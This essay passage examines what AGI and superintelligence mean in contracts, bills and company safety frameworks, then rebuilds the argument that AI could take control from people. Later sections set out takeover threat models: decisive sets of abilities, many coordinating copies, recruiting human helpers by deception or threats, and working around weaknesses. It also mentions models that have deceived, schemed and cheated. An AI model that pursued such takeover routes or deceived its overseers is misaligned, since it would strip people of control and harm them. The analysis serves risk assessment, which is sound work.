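In a longer reply, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus do dispute the performance. They say AGI originally meant robust competence in unfamiliar situations, which success on benchmarks doesn't establish. In an experiment they describe, people and models often reached the same verdict on the reliability of news sources, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to hedge or withhold judgement while the models stayed confident. They also play down AI's mathematical proofs as recombinations of known techniques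 on isolated and sometimes obscure problems. But later the same year, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to a famous problem, Navier–Stokes.

Marcus has proposed a threshold with Miles Brundage. According to AGI Society, they list ten very different tasks and would treat success at eight of them as strong evidence of generality. AGI Society also reports that there is no generally accepted test.

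Todd also answered no in *Do we already have AGI?* in early 2026. At the time, models were worse than almost all humans at any task that took more than a couple of days, such as organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom. Todd accepts that any threshold is ultimately arbitrary but thinks the human level is a natural place to put it. An AI that can do only a narrower range of things than people can is still a tool, whereas one that can do almost everything a person can is more like an addition to the workforce, or even a new species.

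Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term AGI, calls the human level "an arbitrary point". Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* also quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models. In his view, generality is separate from skill, so a calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the early language models were general even though they could barely put a sentence together.

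Goertzel and Todd could both be right. The human level may not be a special point in the range of possible minds, but it could still matter a great deal to humans, who have to work alongside whatever passes it.

### Inside the cloud

Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, traces the confusion to the term AGI, which has always covered a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. The term was still useful for indicating a general direction when AI was far from all of them, but today's systems meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others'. If abilities had risen evenly, AI might have met all the definitions at about the same time. Because abilities are so jagged, there could be long gaps between meeting one definition and meeting another. Serious people announced AGI's arrival in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still thought it was a decade or more away.

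Toner would therefore drop the term "AGI" and have people name the event they mean, such as AI that fully automates AI research, or AI that no longer needs humans to supply its energy and chips. These milestones are also imprecise, since a factory could run almost, but not entirely, without human help. But people who argue about self-sufficient AI are at least arguing about the same thing, which may not be true when they argue about AGI.

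Disagreement like this doesn't show whether AI will surpass humans overall, because we would expect it both if AI were on its way to doing so and if its abilities were going to stay uneven for good.

Toner thinks the term "superintelligence" is still usable because the technology is far enough away that the term's vagueness doesn't matter. That may soon change if the forecasters who expect AI to outperform experts before 2028 are right. Some lawmakers also want to put the term into law, which requires a much more precise definition than conversation does.

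### Contracts that mention AGI

A contract under which rights expire when AGI arrives needs a way to tell that it has arrived. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how OpenAI and Microsoft dealt with this. In 2019 OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, whose commercial rights were to end once OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, but this definition was too loose to settle a dispute with so much money at stake.

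Under a later agreement, AGI would reportedly count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could earn its early investors about $100 billion in profits. In October 2025 the companies instead agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

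A sum of money, a panel's verdict and a calendar date are all easier to establish than the arrival of AGI, but none of them is equivalent to it. OpenAI might earn $100 billion from a system that only writes software, or lose money on a system that can do everything.

In April 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI stopped trying to pinpoint the threshold. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", and that Microsoft's licence would run through 2032. The Decoder reported that the agreement no longer had an AGI clause.

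That September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing" and welcomed them to the AGI era. When someone asked whether this was a formal declaration, he said the term AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Under the previous autumn's terms, a formal declaration would have gone to the expert panel.

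### Bans on superintelligence

Criminal law needs a definite line even more than contracts do. In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for violators. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines the term in two ways. One definition covers any AI whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to reach that level.

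Matching humans is a much lower bar than Bostrom's "greatly exceeds". Chen and colleagues would presumably conclude that models already on sale meet it, and Marcus that they don't. A developer who risks prison needs to know which of them a court would agree with. American courts can also strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids.

The alternative definition covers AI that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Applying it doesn't require comparing AI with people one ability at a time, but nobody can safely test for it by letting a system try. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that the bill would ban systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design biological weapons, deceive humans or modify their own functions. Testers can look for these, though some cases are borderline,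 such as a poker program that bluffs and so deceives humans in one sense. The bill would set up a federal department to write safety rules and approve systems before their release, so officials could decide some of these cases individually.

British campaigners have also defined superintelligence by what it could do. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes a proposal by the MP Alex Sobel that applies the word to AI that can escape human oversight, compromise national security by itself and upset international stability. Sobel has also introduced a bill to prevent the development of superintelligence, although Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law. In an answer published on Westminster Brief, the British government says the definition is still under debate.

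Lawmakers can avoid the question by regulating something they can count. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* summarises an American bill that applies to developers who train a system with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers can work out the total before training starts. But it measures only the computation used in training, so a more efficient method could produce an equally capable system below the limit.

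The law often sets precise cutoffs for vague concepts. Most countries let people vote at 18, although nobody becomes mature on a particular day. The cutoff misclassifies some people on both sides, and voters accept this because judging maturity case by case would be slower and easier to abuse.

In the 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes defining AGI, for the purposes of regulation, as "autonomous general intelligence". Aguirre would reserve the strictest rules for systems that are strong in all three of autonomy, generality and intelligence. A protein-folding program is intelligent in its way but neither general nor autonomous, so it would face lighter rules. Regulators would still have to decide how much of each property counts as strong, so they would have three vague boundaries instead of one. But many systems would clearly fall outside the strictest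 category because they lack one of the properties altogether.

### A separate threshold for each danger

AI companies' safety rules mostly don't use an overall threshold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, sets separate thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it can give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat, regardless of how well it does at unrelated tasks such as reading clocks.

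"Meaningful help" is vague too, and tests may not settle whether a model provides it. Anthropic faced this problem when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not established that the model had crossed the company's threshold for help with dangerous weapons, but it could no longer rule this out, so it applied the stricter protections.

Anthropic was unsure mainly about the facts, but the same policy works when the threshold itself is vague. Regulators could impose safeguards as soon as a system stops being clearly below the threshold, without waiting until it is clearly above. In the example of the AI that improves by one point a month, they would act when the most generous reasonable scorer first puts the AI ahead. The strictest scorer would consider up to twenty months of those precautions unnecessary.

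## Whether the risk argument needs overall superiority

Safety rules that set a separate threshold for each danger don't require anyone to decide whether AI is smarter than people overall. The argument that AI could take control from people can do without that comparison too. Its simple version says that AI will pass "the human level overall", the phrase that the many-abilities objection attacks. Without the phrase, it goes like this:

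1. Some set of abilities would be enough to take control from people, or to keep it, even if people resisted.
2. AI systems may come to have every ability in such a set.
3. Some of those systems may have goals that conflict with people's goals, and may act on them.
4. So there is a risk that AI will take control from people.

According to Premise 1, an AI would not need to surpass humans overall to take control, just as a burglar who can get past the lock and knows when the owners are out doesn't need to be smarter than them overall. Here, a set of abilities is "decisive" if it would be enough to take control.

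In symbols, Reeves's definition of AGI requires aᵢ ≥ hᵢ for every ability i, where aᵢ is the machine's level and hᵢ the human one. The new condition is

aᵢ ≥ tᵢ for every i in S

where S is a decisive set and tᵢ is the level that taking control would require. S may be a short list, so a machine that can't read a clock could still meet the condition. The required level may also differ from the human level. It could be far higher if people defend themselves well, or lower if a system can make thousands of attempts and needs only one to succeed. Nobody has to choose weights.

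To establish premise 1, a defender has to name a set of abilities that would work against the opposition AI would really face, including armies, police forces, engineers who can switch off computers, and any AI systems that still do what people ask. Premise 2 requires one system, or several working together, to have the whole set at the same time. A hacking program at one company and a persuasive chatbot at another don't meet this requirement unless someone or something combines them.

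There may be several decisive sets of abilities. Suppose there are three: planning with hacking and persuasion, planning with weapons research, and planning with AI research. If AI never becomes good at persuasion, only the first set is ruled out, whereas a lasting weakness in planning would rule out all three. The argument requires AI to complete just one set, so a critic who relies on a lasting weakness has to find one that affects every set.

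Premise 3 is about goals, and the number of abilities that make up intelligence has little bearing on it. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, calls the question of goals the key one in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He rejects the view that models will simply do what their makers train them to do, because models have already deceived, schemed and cheated. He also rejects the view that training must produce models that seek power. That view assumes a model single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers have found that models pick up many humanlike motivations from the text they learn from.

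Amodei thinks that models develop strange behaviours for many reasons, and that some will be both persistent and destructive. He doesn't think anyone can show from first principles that misalignment is inevitable or even probable, but he considers it a real risk. That is enough for the rebuilt argument, whose conclusion is only that there is a risk.

### Ayumu and the numerals

Defenders of premise 1 often point to chimpanzees, whose survival now depends largely on what humans decide. Reeves concedes in AGI Friday that an adult human isn't smarter than a chimpanzee in every way. But he notes that humans can irrigate deserts and eradicate diseases, and argues that at some point the chimpanzee's advantages stop mattering.

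The best-known evidence of such an advantage is Ayumu's performance in an experiment Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa published in 2007. Numerals appeared in random places on a touch screen, and white squares then covered them. The player had to touch the squares in numerical order. When five numerals appeared for only 210 milliseconds, about as long as one eye movement takes, Ayumu got about 79 percent of the trials right, and none of the nine people who took the test came close to that score.

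Matsuzawa suggested that human ancestors gave up this kind of memory in exchange for language. He told Live Science, in *Chimps Do Numbers Better Than Humans*, that a chimpanzee arriving at a fig tree has to see at a glance where the ripe fruit is and where the high-ranking males are sitting.

Other researchers thought Ayumu did better only because he had practised more. *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans* (Silberberg and Kearns, 2009) reports that two people matched Ayumu's accuracy after practising the task. *Humans 1, Chimps 0* (Collins, 2024) describes a later study in which Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson trained two university students to do better than Ayumu. Collins had helped spread the original claim in a 2012 blog post and wrote the new post to correct it.

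Those results leave some doubt because five numerals may be too few to show what a chimpanzee can do. In *The Chimp Challenge*, Roberts and Quillinan cite a report of chimpanzees getting 80 percent right with eight numerals, and describe an online game they based on the task. About 170 people played it. On five numerals, 66 players came within 5 percent of Ayumu's performance. On nine numerals, people succeeded in only 75 of 2,347 attempts, and the best player got 18 percent right. The game was easier than the original task because it always used consecutive numerals starting from 1. But half the players made 24 attempts or fewer, while the chimpanzees' results in the original study came from 500 trials.

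Chimpanzees may also have an advantage in speed. In *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees*, Ayumu and another chimpanzee, Cleo, responded in about 0.7 seconds when they had to touch four numerals in order. People took 1 to 1.5 seconds, but they were again new to the task.

It isn't clear that chimpanzees have a better memory for numerals than people with equal practice. If they don't, Ayumu's performance doesn't show that one species can control another without being better at everything.

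### Children and apes on the same tests

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) reports a broader comparison. Chimpanzees and two-and-a-half-year-old children did about equally well on its physical problems. The study also included 32 orangutans, and each participant spent three to five hours on 16 tasks.

The children did better than the chimpanzees on nine tasks, including five of the six social ones. The chimpanzees did better on three: following a reward when its hiding place moved, comparing amounts after the experimenter added to them, and using a stick to pull in something out of reach. Each group therefore did better on some of the physical problems, even though their averages on those problems were equal.

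Herrmann and colleagues asked why human brains are about three times as large as those of other great apes. If a larger brain simply improved every kind of thinking, the children they tested should have outperformed the apes by a similar amount on physical and social tasks, but the children were far ahead only on the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that young children have a special talent for learning from other people, which works as a "bootstrap" for most of what human adults can do.

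This matters for premise 1 because it suggests that a species can achieve a great deal by starting with an advantage in a few abilities, if those abilities help it acquire others. For example, a child who can learn from other people can later learn arithmetic, law and how to fly a helicopter.

The study doesn't show that adult humans are worse than chimpanzees at anything, since the chimpanzees were ten years old on average and the children were toddlers. A safer example is Kelly's squirrel, which can remember where thousands of acorns are better than any person could but can't stop people from building a road through its wood. One species can have power over another without being better at every mental task.

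But humans are far ahead of squirrels and chimpanzees in nearly everything that matters for power, so neither example shows how small or narrow an advantage would be enough. People also have advantages over AI, at least at first, that chimpanzees never had over humans. They build the AI systems, test them before release and own the data centers the systems need to keep running.

### What the Franklin expedition lacked

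The analogy with chimpanzees also assumes that intelligence put humans in charge. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, dispute this, at least for the intelligence of individuals. They accept that an average person is probably better than an average chimpanzee at planning, reasoning about causes and understanding other minds, but they don't think this is enough to explain how humans came to live almost everywhere on Earth.

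Their main example is the Arctic. To survive a winter there, the Central Inuit sewed waterproof boots with a double stitch, using needles that made holes smaller than the thread. They burned seal fat in stone lamps and made short bows from driftwood or antler, strengthened with a web of sinew. Nobody could work all this out alone before freezing.

In 1846 Sir John Franklin's expedition became trapped in the ice at King William Island. It had a hand-picked crew, food for three years and an extensive library, but everyone eventually died. The Netsilik, an Inuit people, had lived in the area for almost a thousand years, and their name for the island's main harbour means "lots of fat". Roald Amundsen later spent two winters on the island. He learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and his crew survived.

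Groups can also lose what they know. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older Polar Inuit in Greenland, and the group lost the knowledge of how to make kayaks and bows. The survivors remembered that these things had existed but couldn't make them for about forty years, until other Inuit arrived and showed them how.

If Boyd and colleagues are right, a machine cleverer than any individual person wouldn't necessarily be able to take over. Franklin's officers starved even though they were no less intelligent than the Netsilik. This is a good objection to the simple argument's step from "more intelligent" to "in control", and it applies even if intelligence is a single quantity.

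It is less reassuring about AI systems, which are unusually well placed to accumulate and share knowledge. A language model starts with much of what people have written. A company can copy a trained model in full, whereas a human expert needs years to train a successor. An epidemic can't wipe out a skill that is stored in several data centres. Amodei expects that the computing power used to train a future model will be enough to run millions of copies of it, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person and able to cooperate with the others.

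These advantages have limits. Franklin had a library too, but it didn't contain what the Netsilik knew. Much practical knowledge has never been written down, and a system that learns mainly from text will lack it unless it can learn from people, as Amundsen did. Current models also keep little of what they learn after training, so a copy that discovers something useful doesn't automatically pass it on to the others, though it can leave notes, or its developers can train the next model on what it found.

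Copies also have the same blind spots. If three people each have a 10 percent chance of missing an error, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is only 0.1 percent. If copies of one model all miss exactly the same errors, the chance stays at 10 percent however many copies check. A human society gets some protection because its members think differently.

### Which abilities would be enough?

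Nick Bostrom's book describes abilities that could make an AI dangerous and calls them "cognitive superpowers". *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, by Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk who formerly ran the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, summarises them. Bostrom imagines a system that can improve AI, hack into software across the world, manipulate people, make a great deal of money, plan better than humans and develop powerful weapons. The list omits most human abilities, including nearly all those used in cooking or looking after small children. But each ability on the list combines several others. For example, planning a takeover that nobody detects takes some understanding of how people think and what they would notice.

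The philosopher Joe Carlsmith proposed a shorter list in the 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* The systems he describes outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They can also make and carry out plans, and they have what he calls strategic awareness, meaning they understand reasonably well how gaining or losing power over people would affect those plans. A chess program makes plans but has no strategic awareness, because its plans involve only the board. Carlsmith doesn't require a system to excel at every task that brings significant power, so his definition allows for uneven abilities.

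The shortest list of abilities contains only automated AI research. This ability gives no control by itself, but a system that could design better AI might obtain the missing abilities that way, much as a child's talent for learning from others leads to its other abilities. In Chalmers's terms, it would be G, the capacity that amplifies itself. Amodei thinks this process has already started, since AI was writing much of Anthropic's code by January 2026. He thought one generation of AI might be able to build the next by itself within one or two years.

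Uneven abilities might be enough to speed up AI research. Morris and colleagues point out that engineering work slows much of this research, so a model that is excellent at coding could speed it up even if it had few original ideas. They add that an unusual skill at learning how to learn might have a similar effect. But Thorstad's doubts about runaway growth apply here, because if people still have to supply the ideas, their pace will limit the whole process.

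Automated research also wouldn't make AI self-sufficient, and Toner treats self-sufficiency as a separate milestone. Taking control and keeping it may therefore require different abilities. An AI might disable a government in a week and then need people to repair its power stations for years. It might threaten or pay them to do so, as human conquerors have often done.

### Why Karnofsky and Amodei avoid the term AGI

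Reeves credits Kenny Easwaran with observing that Karnofsky and Amodei both take the many-sidedness of intelligence seriously enough to avoid the term AGI, preferring to describe the abilities that worry them. Amodei gives a somewhat different reason in the earlier essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, calling AGI "an imprecise term that has gathered a lot of sci-fi baggage and hype", as quoted in *Comments on "Machines of Loving Grace" by Dario Amodei*. Describing what a system can do at least lets a critic object to a particular part of the description.

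Karnofsky argues that the danger doesn't depend on superintelligence. He imagines AI that can do roughly what a person working remotely at a computer can do, and no more. Training such a system would take far more computing power than running it. On one set of estimates, the computers used for training could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each, a number equal to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers.

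Karnofsky compares AI systems to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet who want to bring down our civilisation and can act only through the internet. Most people would find that alarming even if those humans were no cleverer than we are.

With enough workers, AI would not need to be better than people, but it would still need to be about as good at a wide range of things. Several hundred million workers can't make up for an ability they all lack. Larger numbers help most when failure is harmless and success is easy to recognise. If an attempt to break into a copy of some software works one time in a thousand, 3,000 independent attempts have about a 95 percent chance of at least one success. Numbers would help less with bribing a general, because clumsy attempts would probably alert the police.

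Karnofsky also assumes that the copies coordinate against people, to establish what would happen if they did. Whether they would is part of premise 3. Copies of one model might have the same goals, or they might each stick to the job their own user gave them.

Amodei's "powerful AI" comes much closer to overall superiority. He describes it as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to use everything a remote worker uses, and able to work on its own for days or weeks. It is also more skilled than the most capable humans at all the tasks this makes possible. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Someone who thinks AI will always be bad at some kinds of computer work could accept the rebuilt argument and still deny that powerful AI, as Amodei describes it, will ever exist.

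| Proposal | Must the AI be better than people? | Main point in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's superpowers | Yes, by a wide margin at a few things | Whether one system would have them all |
| Carlsmith's systems | Yes, at some tasks that bring power | Which tasks would be enough |
| Automated AI research | Only in one field | Whether it would lead to the other abilities |
| Karnofsky's copies | No | Whether they would cover enough abilities and coordinate |
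| Amodei's powerful AI | Yes, in most relevant fields | Whether AI will become that broad |

Each of these could turn out not to be decisive. They rest on reasoning about what such systems could do, because no AI has ever taken control from people and nobody can safely test whether one could.

### Danger before AGI

According to Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who launched the International AI Safety Report in February 2026, said that there may never be an "AGI moment" if AI's abilities stay jagged. He said systems would be very weak in some ways and dangerous in others, and some might already have dangerous capabilities. The safety report mentions a competition in which an AI agent found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software.

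Bengio was talking at least partly about systems that are dangerous "in the wrong hands". A criminal who uses AI to find a flaw in a bank's software supplies the goal and any skills that the AI lacks. Only together do the two need the decisive set, so the AI's own abilities can be very uneven. Such misuse is a serious danger even if premise 3 is false, but it isn't evidence that AI would take control by itself.

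Kaj Sotala, who has written about AI risk for many years, makes a claim closer to premise 2. Sotala agrees that an AI able to handle about as wide a range of problems as people can would be an existential risk, but thinks AI could also become a serious risk if it were extremely powerful in some domains and far below people in others. Sotala isn't convinced that AGI is near, and warns against concluding from this that the danger is far away too.

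Morris and colleagues describe one way unevenness could make a system more dangerous, which they call the "Golem Problem" after the clay servant of Jewish legend. A model might be superhuman at coding or science but have too little common sense to use those skills safely. Even if it didn't seek power, it could cause a disaster by pursuing a narrow objective without anticipating the consequences. For example, a system told to cut a hospital's electricity bill might find an ingenious way to do so that turns off the vaccine refrigerators.

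### Gaps that keep AI dependent on people

The same paper gives a reason to think that gaps in ability make AI safer. A highly jagged system may be unable to carry out a complicated plan across several fields without human help, and the people who help it can see what it is doing. Morris and colleagues therefore think such a system arguably poses a lower risk of escaping control than one with more even abilities. This is a hypothesis, and they call for research on how unevenness relates to real risks.

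This fits what they say about catastrophes in general. Planning a biological attack, for example, usually takes a combination of reasoning, specialist knowledge and practical skills. They recommend monitoring a system's weakest relevant abilities as well as its strongest. A model that is brilliant at mathematics but has very little memory or planning skill is unlikely to have much effect on society.

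Both claims can be true because they concern different dangers. Exceptional ability in a few areas is enough for misuse and accidents, since a person misusing an AI can supply the abilities it lacks, and an accident requires no plan. Taking control against resistance requires a plan that stays coherent for a long time, so a missing ability is more likely to hinder it.

Dependence on people protects them only if the system can't succeed without them or understands that it can't. An AI that was good at sabotage but bad at foresight might attack the electricity grid without realising that its own computers would stop. It would fail to keep control, but people would still be left without electricity.

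Easwaran sees the risk similarly. He expects even very skilled systems to fail in odd ways, which makes him doubt the usual stories in which an AI smoothly solves every problem. But he doesn't think these failures would eliminate the existential risk.

An AI with uneven abilities might attempt a takeover and fail partway through, perhaps because it broke into thousands of computers and then told a customer. Such a failure would warn people before a more competent system came along, but the warning would help only if the damage was small enough to survive and people acted on it.

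### Working around a weakness

An AI system may not have to overcome a weakness if it can get something else to do the work. People do this constantly. Someone who can't drive takes a taxi, and most company directors rely on others to repair their computers because they couldn't do it themselves.

A single weakness can block an AI's plan, and removing it can quickly make the plan much more likely to succeed. Suppose a plan has five independent steps, and the AI has a 90 percent chance of completing each of four steps but only a 10 percent chance of completing the fifth. The whole plan then has about a 7 percent chance of success. If the AI finds a helper who raises the chance on the fifth step to 80 percent, the plan's chance rises to about 52 percent.

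The helper could be a tool, such as a calculator or a robot that the AI controls through a computer, or another model that is good at what the first one does badly. Morris and colleagues note that tools could substantially change a profile measured on the model alone. For example, one model scored higher on the ARC puzzles when software retained its reasoning.

The helper could also be a person. Karnofsky suggests that AI systems might recruit people through deception, threats or sincere promises to treat them well later, and have them rent property and servers. He thinks this answers the objection that AI has no body. Amodei adds that people already do a great deal of work for others they have never met. Many helpers wouldn't need to know what they were part of, just as a courier doesn't usually ask what is in a parcel.

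An AI that relies on people risks discovery. If it needs 20 helpers and each has an independent 5 percent chance of becoming suspicious and reporting it, the chance that at least one will report it is about 64 percent. Dependence on people is therefore some protection even when the AI can find willing helpers, provided they can report to someone who will take them seriously.

Some abilities are harder to borrow than others. A system that can't read clocks can ask someone the time, but one that can't tell when people are lying to it will have trouble choosing an honest adviser, because the choice requires the ability it lacks. It is also hard for a system to get help with a weakness it doesn't know about. KataGo didn't detect the danger of the ring trick, so it had no way of asking for help. To work around a gap, a system has to recognise it, find suitable help and judge the quality of that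 help. A system that is bad at those things can't easily use its strengths to make up for its other weaknesses.

An AI that could teach itself whatever it was bad at would no longer need a helper who might report it.

### Which weaknesses would block the argument?

The rebuilt argument doesn't use the phrase "smarter than humans", so Kelly's claim that the phrase is meaningless doesn't affect it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's point about rival scoring models doesn't affect it either, because whether a set of abilities is decisive depends on what would happen if an AI with those abilities tried to take control. People may disagree about that, but their disagreement would be about a prediction rather than about how much each ability should count.

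Their point still applies to the evidence. A system with an excellent average on benchmarks may not have a decisive set of abilities, because the average can hide the lack of an ability that every such set requires. A system can also make a bizarre mistake and still have a decisive set, since the mistake may involve an ability that no such set requires. Anyone who cites a misread clock as a reason not to worry therefore has to explain why a decisive set would require the ability to read clocks.

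The prediction that people will always be better than AI at something bears on premise 2 only if AI's lasting weakness is in an ability that every decisive set requires, is serious enough to stop a plan, and can't be offset with tools, other models or hired people. Poor taste in music or clumsiness with laundry wouldn't meet these conditions, and Kelly's essay doesn't name a weakness that would.

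Long-term learning, at which current models are very weak, is a better candidate. Taking control from people would probably take longer than a single conversation, and a system that forgot each week's setbacks would repeat its mistakes. A critic who expected this weakness to last would have a serious objection to premise 2. But written records might be good enough if the plan were one that people could carry out by working from files.
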